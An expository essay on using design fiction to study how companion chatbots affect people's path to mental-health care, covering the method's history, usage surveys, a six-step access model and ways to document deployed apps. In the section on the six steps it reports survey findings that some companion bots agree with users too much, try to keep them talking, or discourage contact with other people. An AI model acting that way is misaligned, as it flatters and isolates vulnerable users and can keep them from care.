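# Design fiction as a way to evaluate how companion chatbots influence access to care

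## Design fiction, companion chatbots and access to care

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Millions of people already use one. Some of them are depressed, ill or in danger, and need a doctor, a therapist or a crisis worker. The chatbot may make them more likely to get that help, make them less likely to get it, or have no effect. Someone has to find out which, such as a health service deciding whether to recommend the app, a regulator, or the company itself before it changes how the chatbot responds to talk of suicide.

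Design fiction is one method for studying how companion chatbots influence access to care. It places an invented or altered technology in a story world so that people can examine and debate its consequences. Designers developed it for things that did not exist yet. It can still be useful for companion chatbots, which anyone can already download, but for a narrower purpose than usual.

### What design fiction is

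The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling coined the term in 2005, more or less in passing, while trying to explain how design thinking had affected his writing. Seven years later, in an interview with Slate (2012), he defined it as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". Diegesis is a word from media theory for the world in which a story takes place. A diegetic prototype is therefore a technology that exists and works inside a story, whether or not it exists outside it. Sterling's example was the flat tablet in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Nobody could buy one in 1968, but on screen it works, and a viewer can start to think about wanting one. (Decades later the same prop turned up in the lawsuits between Samsung and Apple.)

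Suspending disbelief is different from deceiving people. Sterling told Slate that a hoax, such as a metal bracelet that supposedly cures cancer, is fraud and not design fiction, because the hoaxer wants the audience to believe that the thing is real. This distinction is easier to maintain for an imaginary gadget than for a chatbot with a brand name and a large audience, because readers can mistake an invented story about the chatbot for news.

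Lindley and Coulton broke Sterling's sentence into three conditions in *Back to the Future*, a short position paper from 2015. A design fiction creates a story world, prototypes something within that world, and does so to create a "discursive space", meaning an occasion for people to discuss what they have seen. The third condition separates design fiction from a thriller about a murderous chatbot, which has a story world and a working technology but whose writer mostly wants the audience to keep watching. The conditions leave the form largely open, and Lindley and Coulton think this explains why other researchers found the method hard to define. Designers have made fictions out of films, objects, graphics and even abstracts for imaginary research papers.

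Many of these objects are deliberately dull. How We Get To Next describes a British project on sensors in public spaces, in which the team made fictional council leaflets, identity cards for residents' bins and local newspaper articles. The team then met local residents to ask what the public should know about such sensors and whether anyone would get a choice about them. People know how to react to a leaflet, and they can object to specific parts of it.

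### Where the method came from

Design fiction draws heavily on the work of the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby. Their critical design used objects to question assumptions about the role of products in everyday life, whereas most designers aim to solve a problem or sell something. They also popularised speculative design, which applies the same approach to "what if?" questions about the future. Lindley and Coulton take from Dunne and Raby the idea that the purpose is to prompt discussion rather than predict the future.

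Julian Bleecker, of the design practice Near Future Laboratory, turned Sterling's passing phrase into a method in his essay *Design Fiction* (2009). He recalls that he set out to write a journal article but had more to say than a peer-reviewed journal would accept. The essay combined Sterling's phrase with the diegetic prototype, a concept David Kirby had developed in studying how films influence real technologies, and with Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell's proposal to read science fiction alongside research on ubiquitous computing. Bleecker wrote that a fictional world needs only enough detail to set the imagination going, because people are good at filling in the habits and routines that would surround an unfamiliar object.

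Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, took up the method over the next decade. In 2015, Lindley and Coulton reported that their colleagues found it interesting but did not yet see it as a respectable research method. For *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's most cited work and read 205 papers in full. They found that technology still drives most of the field's thinking about the future, though a growing body of work challenges that. They treat design fiction as one of three related practices. Speculative design explores possibilities, including improbable ones; critical design sets out to cause controversy; and design fiction relies most heavily on storytelling. Design fiction also tends to be more neutral in tone, which makes it better suited to studying access to care.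 A designer who has already decided that companion chatbots are harmful will not learn much about how they affect access by making critical design about them.

Companies tell stories about the future too. *Vapourworlds and Design Fiction* (Coulton and Lindley, 2017) compares design fiction with another kind of technology vision that also builds a world around a prototype, and distinguishes them by the maker's intention. A launch film in which a lonely man cheers up after talking to his new companion chatbot might meet the first two of the three conditions, but its makers want to sell the chatbot, and a debate would probably get in the way.

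### The difference from an ordinary use scenario

A scenario is one story about particular people using a particular system in a particular setting. Sanchez and colleagues note that HCI researchers have written scenarios for decades, nearly always to picture the future contexts in which people will use a technology, and often to suggest a new product or use. A use scenario for a companion chatbot might read as follows.

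Dara, a student, cannot sleep after a break-up. She opens a companion app and writes for twenty minutes. Because she has mentioned sleep every night for two weeks, the app shows her the booking page of the campus counselling service. She books an appointment and goes to bed.

This story describes intended use, and a design team can work from it. They need a way to detect repeated mentions of sleep, a rule for when to show the page, and an agreement with the counselling service. But because the story ends happily, it gives the team no reason to ask what happens when Dara closes the page.

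A design fiction about the same app could be a notice on the counselling service's website, dated two years from now. It announces that students may attach a "companion summary" of their recent chats instead of filling in the intake questionnaire, and that the Thursday walk-in session will close because fewer students now ask for a first appointment. The companion summary is the diegetic prototype. The notice describes no failure, and its fictional author was probably pleased with it. A reader might still ask whether fewer students sought appointments because they felt better or because a nightly chat made the problem feel less urgent. The reader might also ask what Dara would leave out of her chats once she knew that a counsellor would read the summary, and where a student without a companion would go on a Thursday.

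Use scenarios and design fictions overlap, since a careful use scenario can include failures and a lazy design fiction can be an advertisement. It is more useful to distinguish them by purpose. A use scenario is meant to help a team build a product, while a design fiction is meant to get people debating whether the product is good before anyone has decided.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

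Marketing is a poor basis for defining companion chatbots. Replika and Character.AI are sold as companions and ChatGPT is not, but people use them in overlapping ways. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 of them. Participants ranked sixteen roles that the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the highest score. Replika users ranked "friend" highest, at 13.0 on average, and ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, at 14.2. But Replika users also gave "assistant" an average of 10.0, the same as "partner", and ChatGPT users ranked "therapist" (8.1) above "friend" (7.2). For a study of access to care, the ChatGPT result matters more than the Replika one, because a user may be getting something like therapy from a product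 that is not marketed as a companion.

People's own answers are also an unreliable guide to whether they use a chatbot as a companion. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform on which users talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Of the 237 who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. That figure may overstate companionship, because donors gave about twenty sessions each, and some of those sessions were role-play that the user may not have meant seriously. Still, a study that recruited only the 11.8% would miss many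 companion users, so the definition here is based on use rather than label.

Usage figures also depend heavily on the definition chosen. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives the largest figure for American adults, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". That figure includes anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives much lower figures from the Pew Research Center, with 10% of American adults using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for company.

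The Elon and Pew results are more consistent than they appear. Of Elon's 27%, about a third (32%) had used AI to discuss their feelings, and a fifth had used it for companionship when lonely. Those groups make up roughly 9% and 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figures, although the two organisations asked different questions of somewhat different populations. The 27% is not the share of Americans with an AI companion, because most of that group used AI for entertainment.

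Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center also asked its companion users which chatbots they had used, and 83% said ChatGPT, 64% Google Gemini and 8% Character.AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that the polling firm YouGov surveyed the sample of 1,000 people in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. A study of companion chatbots that excluded general assistants would miss most of what this group uses.

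The numbers are higher among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third (33%) had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The Gallup researchers cautioned that they could not determine from their data whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains the link. They also could not determine whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them.

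### Six steps between a person and care

Access to care is a person's progress from recognising a need, through seeking and reaching a service, to receiving help and staying with it. The same chatbot can help at one step and hinder at the next, so a single judgement of its overall effect is too blunt. Dividing the path into six steps makes it easier to say which part of access a story or measurement is about. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center collected several answers that bear on these steps, though they mostly concern feelings and conversations rather than appointments.

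1. Recognising a need. Someone who has slept badly and felt flat for two months may think of it as tiredness. A chatbot can name the problem: it can point out that these are common signs of depression and that treatment exists. It can also accept the user's own account too readily, and 35% of Elon's companion users said that their bot at times agrees with them too much. Other people matter at this step as well, since a friend or a parent is often the one who notices. One respondent told the chatbot about being depressed and put on a smile for friends and family, so that they would not worry. The people best placed to notice then have less to go on.

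2. Deciding to seek help. A user can try out a shameful sentence on a chatbot before saying it to a person. But about half of Elon's companion users (51%) said that talking to AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and this relief can work in either direction. It may give someone the energy to phone a clinic in the morning, or it may relieve distress just enough that the call can wait another week. Another respondent valued AI as a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action". The last word is the troubling one, because action is what a crisis service exists to take.

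3. Finding a service. Here a chatbot can be plainly useful. It can explain the difference between a psychologist and a psychiatrist, list free services nearby, or give a crisis number. Any such suggestion, link or handover to a human service is a referral. A referral does not show that the person reached the service, and a number for the wrong country or a clinic with no places may use up the one attempt that the user was going to make.

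4. Making contact. A chatbot can draft the email or rehearse the phone call. It can also simply carry on the conversation, and at two in the morning that is easier than dialling. Of Elon's companion users, 27% said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% that it at times discourages them from talking with other people. Six per cent is small, but among people who need urgent help it would not have to be large to matter.

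5. Being seen. Between the first call and the first appointment there may be months of waiting. A companion could make the wait bearable, or make it so bearable that the user cancels. Once in the room, a patient who has already put the problem into words may give the clinician a clearer account. The patient may also arrive attached to a diagnosis that the chatbot suggested. And 39% of Elon's companion users have told AI things that they would not tell other people, which leaves open whether the clinician ever hears them.

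6. Continuing. Treatment is often dull or uncomfortable, and people drop out. A chatbot can remind someone to do the exercises that a therapist set, or explain that a side effect usually passes. It can also contradict the therapist, or offer a more agreeable conversation in the week when the therapist's questions start to hurt.

Effects along this path can be counted as displaced or added care-seeking. Displaced care-seeking is care that a person would have sought without the chatbot but does not seek with it. Added care-seeking is care that a person seeks only because of the chatbot. The same feature can displace care-seeking in some people and add it in others. Both terms depend on a comparator, which is what would have happened, or what happened to similar people, without the chatbot or the feature under study. A man who talks to a companion every night and never sees a doctor is a case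 of displacement only if he would have seen one without the chatbot. Otherwise, he may be better off for the company. It is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot, as Gallup's researchers found with friendship, and it is no easier with care. A displaced visit is also not always a loss, since some distress passes without professional help.

### Imagining a product that people already use

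Most people who use design fiction choose it because they have nothing to observe. Burdick (2018), who made a design fiction about digital tools for literary interpretation, explains the choice by the need to design things that did not yet exist. A team evaluating a planned product has no users, records or complaints to study, so a story or a mock-up is about as close to evidence as it can get. The main risk is that the team will imagine the product or its effects poorly.

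Once a chatbot has been deployed, researchers can survey its users, interview them, read chats that they donate, compare clinic records or run a trial. All of these are better ways than a story to learn how the chatbot affects its present users. A story can at most show a possible route to benefit or harm, not how many people take it. Anyone with an idea for a scenario should therefore first ask whether it could be studied directly, since the product may already be on sale. In an interview with Nicolas Nova, Sterling recalled a panel at which science-fiction writers complained that they would think up something far-fetched or satirical, then find it on the shelves at Wal-Mart. Writers who invent features for companion chatbots should expect the same to happen quickly.

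Observation also has a weakness, because deployed chatbots keep changing. Manoli and colleagues recount how OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, restored it for a time after widespread user complaints, and worked to make its successor "warmer and friendlier". A researcher who had spent that summer measuring how the chatbot affected people's willingness to see a doctor would have had results for a product that had since changed but kept the same name.

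That leaves four things for which imagination is still the better tool, or the only one.

Chatbot use is harder to study than social media, as Newsday points out, because the conversations are private. About a fifth of the 1,131 people in the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues donated their chats, and those with the most to hide may well have been the least willing to do so. Clinics have records of the people who came, but not of those who talked to a chatbot and decided not to come. The chatbot company may hold the conversation, but it does not normally learn whether the user phoned anyone afterwards. A design fiction scenario can follow one such person from the chat to the decision not to seek care, and so suggest where researchers might look for others.

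Design fiction is most traditionally used to evaluate features that a company has not yet released, such as a companion that could book an appointment by itself or send a user's recent chats to a clinician. In these cases the team is evaluating a planned product, but it already knows a good deal about the users who will receive it.

Slow effects are harder to evaluate. Sanchez and colleagues point to calls for designers to think about consequences 5 to 20 years ahead, since some develop too slowly to show up in a short study. Companion chatbots have not existed in their present form for that long. In the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, only 17% of companion users had been in the relationship for three years or more. Nobody can yet observe a 30-year-old who has had a companion chatbot since age 12 and has to decide whether to tell a doctor about a lump or a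 low mood. A story about that person would have to account for the years in between, and Sanchez and colleagues complain that work on distant futures often skips them.

Institutions may change as well, and a study of chatbot users could miss this entirely. An insurer might require a month with a chatbot before it pays for a therapist, or a school might let its counsellor's post lapse because pupils seem to be coping. Either change would make access to care worse, even for people who have never opened a companion app. The notice about the Thursday walk-in is a story of this kind, about a counselling service, with little mention of the chatbot.

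## Choosing questions that a story can answer

Before writing a scenario, the team has to decide what kind of claim it wants to make, because a story that supports one claim well may not support another at all.

Colin, a bus driver, has slept badly and felt low since his divorce. He has a first appointment with a counsellor on Friday. On Wednesday night he talks to his companion chatbot about the divorce for an hour, and afterwards he feels better than he has in weeks. He then taps the cancellation link in a text message from the counselling service.

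### Six kinds of claim

A team could try to use Colin's story for any of the claims below. It would work for half of them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A talk with a companion chatbot can lead someone to cancel an appointment. | A story that people who know the service find believable |
| Route | Relief comes before the appointment does, and cancelling takes one tap. | A believable story with every step spelled out |
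| Conflict of values | Colin's freedom to decide for himself conflicts with his chance of early treatment. | Readers' reactions to a story |
| Frequency | One user in twenty with an appointment cancels it after such a talk. | A count of real users |
| Cause | Users cancel appointments that they would have kept without the chatbot. | A comparator, such as similar people without the chatbot |
| Comparison | Users of this chatbot cancel more often than users of its rival. | The same measurement on similar users of both |

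A claim that something is possible needs only one case, and a coherent story supplies one. This case is weaker than a real one because Colin is fictional. The team can say only that nothing it knows about chatbots, counselling services or divorced bus drivers rules him out, and someone else may know something that does. For example, if the service accepts cancellations only by phone during office hours, Colin has to wait overnight and has time to reconsider, so the story is no longer plausible.

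To write a story about how a chatbot affects access to care, the team has to put events in order and give a reason for each. A survey might show that companion users cancel more appointments without showing why. Colin's story suggests one possible reason. He feels better on Wednesday, two days before his counselling appointment, and already has the cancellation link on his phone. The service could remove the link, or the chatbot could ask him on Wednesday what he hopes to get out of Friday's appointment. The team still has to find out whether this has happened to any real person.

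Stories work best for questions about conflicts of values, because readers bring their own values to a fictional case. Colin might resent a chatbot that nags him about counselling. A counsellor who reads the story might think the chatbot should nag him, and someone from the company might prefer him to keep talking to it. The team can record that disagreement without knowing how many users are like Colin. Most computing researchers who use scenarios have similar aims. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers and sorted them by main aim. Of these, 22 aimed to learn what people need and value, 12 to help marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own, 10 to provoke ethical reflection, 10 to anticipate threats, and 5 to explore perceptions and impacts of new technologies. A researcher can pursue any of these aims without counting what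 users do.

Stories cannot show how often something happens, and collecting more of them does not help. Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum (2020), in *Evaluating Design Fiction*, recall an essay on climate change in which the novelist Jonathan Franzen described imagining future scenarios and counting those in which people acted together in time to avert catastrophe. He wrote that he could run ten thousand scenarios and all of them ended badly. Franzen was counting what he could imagine, so another ten thousand would have taught him nothing more about the climate.

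The same mistake is easier to make when the stories come from many people. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) collected short stories from 106 Americans about the future impact of personal chatbots. Forty-seven of the stories described benefits to individuals and 40 described harms to them. These are counts of stories, written by people who knew that the best tenth would earn an extra two dollars, so they can't show that chatbots help more people than they hurt. Some undesirable impact appeared in 59% of White participants' stories and 44% of other participants' stories, though the sample was small and Kieslich and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. A different set of writers could have produced a different balance with the same chatbots. The counts are useful for what Kieslich and colleagues wanted to do, which was to map what people hope for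 and fear.

The problem with using stories to test causal claims is less obvious: the writer can put the effect into the story. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write stories about the harms of AI in the news, then rewrite each one as if the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act were in force. They asked 234 people to rate the stories on five-point scales, and the rewritten versions were rated 0.38 points less severe on average. In one story, a reader named Mary cannot escape a stream of partisan news. In the rewritten version, she sees the label "AI-generated", becomes suspicious and looks for articles by human authors with opposing arguments. Raters found that version two points less severe, but the label worked on Mary because GPT-4 wrote that it did. The ratings show how bad each story seemed to its readers, and the paper mostly calls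 the effects "perceived". If a team gave Colin's chatbot a reminder feature and rewrote the ending so that he kept his appointment, readers would probably prefer the new version too, but that would not show whether reminders work.

Stories can serve as test material for comparing companion chatbots. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes 25 scenarios for conversations between simulated users and an AI companion. Some scenarios, such as a disclosure about money, apply to every simulated user, while others fit a particular profile, such as withdrawal and self-harm for a user with depression. A team could put the same 25 scenarios to two chatbots and compare their replies. It would not learn which chatbot's users are more likely to see a doctor, because simulated users don't make real decisions about care.

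### Counting the lost and the gained

Colin's cancellation is displaced care-seeking if he would have gone on Friday without the chatbot. A story about added care-seeking is just as easy to write. Ruth has felt flat since the winter and has never thought of telling anyone. Her companion chatbot suggests that this could be depression and that her doctor can help, and on Monday she phones the surgery. Ruth's story doesn't make Colin's less believable. To find out whether the chatbot increases or reduces care-seeking overall, researchers have to count how many users act like Colin and how many act like Ruth.

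Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 users need care and 30% of them would seek it without the chatbot. That makes 30,000 people in Colin's position and 70,000 in Ruth's. If the chatbot stops 10% of the 30,000 from seeking care, 3,000 fewer people seek it. If it also leads 5% of the 70,000 to seek care, 3,500 more people do, for a net gain of 500. If it leads only 4% of them to seek care, the increase is 2,800 and the net effect is a loss of 200.

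In general:

Net change in the number of people who seek care = N[b(1 − s) − ds]

- N is the number of users who need care.
- s is the share of them who would seek it without the chatbot.
- d is the share of those seekers whom the chatbot displaces.
- b is the share of everyone else whom the chatbot brings to seek care.

With s at 30% and d at 10%, the net effect changes sign when b is about 4.3%. The stories of Colin and Ruth fit either side of that line equally well. No sentence in either story would need to change, and a reader who found both completely convincing would still have no idea whether the chatbot had raised the share of users who seek care from 30% to 30.5% or lowered it to 29.8%. (A difference that small also takes a large study to detect.)

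The formula's result also depends heavily on whom the question is about, so asking about "users" in general mixes groups with very different outcomes. *Adaptive LLM Agents* (2025) uses design fiction to explore a mental-health companion for people who have symptoms of depression and anxiety but no diagnosis, and often no access to professional care. Few of these people would seek care without the chatbot. If s is 5%, with d still at 10% and b at 5%, the chatbot displaces 500 people and adds 4,750, although some of those 4,750 may find no service to take them. Among students with a free counselling service nearby, s might be 60%, and the same chatbot would displace 6,000 and add only 2,000.

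Even a correct total can be misleading because the formula counts everyone equally. A net gain of 500 would be a poor result if most of the 3,000 people who stayed away were severely ill and most of the 3,500 newcomers were not.

### Judging a design fiction by the knowledge it seeks

If a story can support only some claims, reviewers should not judge every story by the same standard. Baumer and colleagues make this argument for design fiction in general, and think that reviewers often apply standards that do not match the knowledge the work is meant to produce. To illustrate, they invented a conference paper that combined field research on a marginalised group with a set of design fictions, and wrote five fictional reviews of it. All five reviewers rate themselves as experts, but their verdicts range from definite reject to definite accept. One demands proof that the provocative ideas have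 "opened up" anything, another wants characters, a plot and more critical theory, and a third wants the researchers to build prototypes, or at least ask users what they think.

Baumer and colleagues conclude that a reviewer should first identify what kind of knowledge a design fiction seeks, then apply the standards of the tradition that produces that knowledge. They insist that this does not mean "anything goes". A reviewer shouldn't reject a small qualitative study because its results aren't statistically significant, but the study still has to be a good one of its kind. They describe six traditions, which they call evaluative frames, and three of these suit a study of access to care particularly well.

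A team that wants to claim a possibility or a route can treat its story as a thought experiment, a simulation that people run in their heads using what they already know about the world. Scientists have long used thought experiments, such as Galileo's on falling bodies. The reviewer asks whether the story brings out people's beliefs about what is possible or desirable so that others can examine them, not what result a real experiment would have given. Baumer and colleagues believe that such stories can offer real insight into social problems but never certainty, and they note that a story about a bridge is not enough to go on when building a real one.

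The frame of scenarios and personas suits a team that wants to turn a route into a design requirement. A persona is a composite character who represents a pattern among real users. In this frame, the reviewer asks whether a designer would know what to do next. Baumer and colleagues give the example of an engineer who uses a set of scenarios to work out whether a cash machine could ever pay out without a PIN. The designers of a companion app could check in the same way whether a user can mention suicide and close the app without seeing a crisis number. This method works for the fixed parts of the app, but less well for the chatbot's replies, which vary between conversations.

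A user study is the natural way to frame questions about conflicts of values. The story is a prompt, and the findings are about the people who respond to it. A crude or deliberately broken story can work well if the reactions are informative. The reviewer looks instead at who took part, how the researchers worded the task, and perhaps whether they checked their interpretations with the participants.

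The remaining frames are less central here. Critics using literary theory ask what assumptions a fiction reveals about its technology and how thoroughly it explores the consequences, but they don't require it to be realistic. A story in which a whole town gives up doctors for companions might do well by that standard and still be useless to a clinic manager. In studio critique, which comes from art schools, teachers and fellow students review a piece of work to help its maker improve it, so it suits a draft better than a finished evaluation. Critical design tries to make people question what they take for granted. It could start a good public argument about whether lonely people should have to depend on a company, although Baumer and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that its audience already agrees with it.

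Baumer and colleagues deliberately provide no checklist, and their argument is mostly a defence of design fiction against unfair demands. It also implies that a team must accept the limits of its chosen frame in its conclusions as well as in its methods section. A team that presents Colin as a thought experiment and asks reviewers to excuse the lack of data cannot then conclude that companion chatbots reduce attendance at counselling.

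### Should design fiction predict?

Many scholars would reply that design fiction was never meant to forecast anything. Blythe and Encinas, in *Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design* (2018), accept that fiction sometimes predicts accurately, but they value it mainly for ambiguous objects that help people think carefully about a technology. Sanchez and colleagues likewise report that advocates of speculative methods prefer provoking discussion and questioning assumptions to using familiar forecasting tools. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) goes further and treats predicting future events as impossible, so scenario-writing should aim for plausibility instead. A story can also be worth writing because it helps prevent what it describes, as Colin's story might if the counselling service read it and removed the cancelling link.

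A critic can accept all of this and still object to the word "evaluation". Suppose a health service commissions an evaluation of a companion chatbot, then has to decide whether to recommend the app and whether to keep its Thursday walk-in session. Both decisions depend on what the service expects patients to do. If the report describes only possibilities, someone at the service still has to predict what patients will do, and may base that prediction on the most memorable story.

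The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a similar slide in ethics. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement for sentences that begin with a mere possibility and end with a demand for immediate action. It is fair to say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But accusing people of complicity in murder because they doubt that the research will succeed drops the "if" and treats a possible treatment as a real one.

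Nordmann mainly criticized arguments about technology that might never exist, and he set aside things like glasses and Viagra, whose effects people can already get. Companion chatbots also already exist, but arguments about them can still treat a possibility as if it were established, by assuming that what could happen to one patient happens to many. For example, "If a chatbot can talk a patient out of an appointment, clinics must warn patients about chatbots" bases a policy for all patients on one conceivable case. Nordmann also complained that such arguments skip the present conditions that decide whether the "if" holds. Researchers can study those conditions for a chatbot already in use.

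Readers may take a story as likely even when a disclaimer calls it "plausible, not probable". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate extreme outcomes for the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. Depending on their group, participants gave extremes that were still "probable", still "plausible", or "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave values that did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones. A follow-up analysis found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. This evidence is indirect, because participants estimated numbers rather than read stories. Still, a team that calls Colin's story plausible should expect some readers to think it is likely. Scholars also disagree about what "plausible"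 means, as *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) points out.

Careful research can also produce results that look much like a forecast. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) extended the method of rewriting stories to whole packages of policies. A language model rewrites the stories under each package, and a model aligned with ordinary people's ratings scores the change in harm. A search algorithm then weighs those scores together with cost and public support. For political manipulation alone, there were about two billion possible packages, and the search began from three stories. The researchers rightly caution that the scores reflect perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and that policymakers should test promising options by other means. But a policymaker who receives a ranked list is still likely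 to consider the highest-ranked packages first.

Other researchers agree that decisions need predictions and want to make better ones. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose running controlled experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. Participants enter different versions of a simulated future, and researchers measure what they think and do. These experiments may lack prospective validity, meaning that findings about an imagined situation may not match behaviour once that situation is real. Participants may misjudge their own future behaviour, and the technology or the society around it may turn out differently. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying near-term technologies, effects that show up quickly, and changes of moderate size. By that standard, a mock app could test whether people keep a pretend appointment after a soothing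 chat, but not whether a generation raised with companion chatbots will trust doctors less. A story may be the only way to explore that second question.

On balance the critic is right about any study that ends in a recommendation, except when the harm is severe and easy to prevent. If a story leads a team to notice that the app could show a crisis number for the wrong country, the company should fix it at once, without waiting to learn how often it happens. Closing the Thursday walk-in, however, is hard to undo, affects people who have never used the app, and makes sense only if the demand has really gone. The service can use a story to work out what to measure, but it has to take those measurements before it decides.

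### A test for a well-posed question

Before writing the story, the team can write down, in one sentence, the conclusion it hopes to publish. It should then sketch an equally believable story with the opposite ending. In Colin's second story, he talks to the chatbot for an hour on Wednesday, feels better, and goes to his appointment on Friday because he finally knows what he wants to say.

The claim that a talk with a companion chatbot can lead someone to cancel an appointment still holds after the second story, since both versions of Colin could exist. The claim that Colin's freedom conflicts with his chance of early treatment also holds, whichever way he decides. But the second story casts doubt on the general claim that companion chatbots lead people to cancel appointments, because either Colin might be typical and a third story would not show which. The same problem applies to a claim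 that one chatbot does better than another. When the second story puts a claim in doubt, the team needs a count, a comparator or a weaker claim.

A design fiction cannot answer "Do companion chatbots reduce access to mental-health care?" A better question is "How could relief after a late-night talk lead someone who has booked a first counselling appointment to cancel it, and what would users, counsellors and the company each want the chatbot to do at that moment?" This question specifies a person, a point on the way to care and something that the chatbot does. The team can also check whether the answer is plausible. If a receptionist explains that nobody can cancel at night, the team needs a different story.

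## Writing scenarios about a chatbot already in use

A question like "How could relief after a late-night talk lead someone to cancel a first appointment?" already contains most of a plot. When the chatbot is on sale, the team can find out many of the remaining details, such as whether the app shows a crisis number, which number it is, and what happens when the user closes the message. Inventing these details would make the story about a different product.

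### Record the product first

Researchers can study an app even when the company won't share its code or data. In *The walkthrough method*, Light, Burgess and Duguay start with documents: what the maker says the app is for, how it earns money and what rules it sets. They then go slowly through the app's screens, from sign-up through everyday use to closing the account, taking screenshots and notes. Going slowly helps them notice details that regular users no longer see, such as a "Report" button that is harder to find than the others.

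For a study of access to care, the team should also type in what its characters will say, including a mild complaint about sleep, a plain description of depression and a mention of suicide. It should try each in several wordings and on several days, because the replies vary. It should follow every referral to its end and note the country, the opening hours and the price. It should read a crisis line's opening hours rather than ring to check them, since a test call takes up a crisis worker's time. The team should repeat all this with free and paid accounts, and with accounts for adults and teenagers. It should then try to delete each account, because a companion chatbot might respond by saying that it will miss the user. Light and colleagues point out that when people try to delete their Facebook accounts, the site shows them pictures of friends who will miss them.

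The team also needs a plan for contact with real people. Light and colleagues warn that other users may approach a researcher's dummy account, and that a message of distress on a peer-support app would need careful handling. With a chatbot, a crisis staged by the researcher may reach a real person. Brinsa explains in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that trained reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to alert a parent when ChatGPT's system detects signs that a teenager might hurt themselves.

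Every entry in the record needs a date. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Character.AI would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. A page for parents by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists both the two-hour limit and the ban. A writer who skimmed that page could write a scenario in which a 16-year-old chats for two hours a night, which the company no longer allows. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was bankrupt a year later. Anyone who now sets a scenario on Character.AI has to decide whether the app still exists in the story.

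Laws belong in the record too, because they affect what a character sees on the screen. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require the provider to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to crisis resources. Oregon's also requires "additional intervention" if the user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral, so a user there could get different help from someone in another state who typed the same messages.

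A documented feature can also fail in practice. Brinsa describes a test from October 2026 in which the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds and linked each to a parent's account. The researchers then asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parent accounts received warnings within 15 minutes of the questions turning to suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. Another group of testers found that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. The entry in the record should therefore include which account received a warning, in which country, after how long and about what, rather than just "ChatGPT warns parents".

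### Choose people and settings

Baumer and colleagues contrast two films about the future. *A Day Made of Glass*, by the glass company Corning, shows generic people in generic situations, while *Ambition*, made for the European Space Agency, follows a particular teacher and student. Generic characters are especially unhelpful in a story about access to care, because access depends on particulars such as shift work, insurance, a shared phone or who else is home at night.

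Teams can take these details from research and from people who know the setting. *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025) is a good model. Its researchers looked up what wears down people who care for a relative with dementia, found eight stressors, including lack of support, relationship tensions and burnout, and built a scenario around each. For *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of what 23 adolescents want from health AI, researchers developed the scenarios with four doctors who treat children. Doctors can correct a great deal in a story about a clinic, but they know less about the people who never come. For those people, the team also needs someone else, such as a youth worker or a user who decided against treatment.

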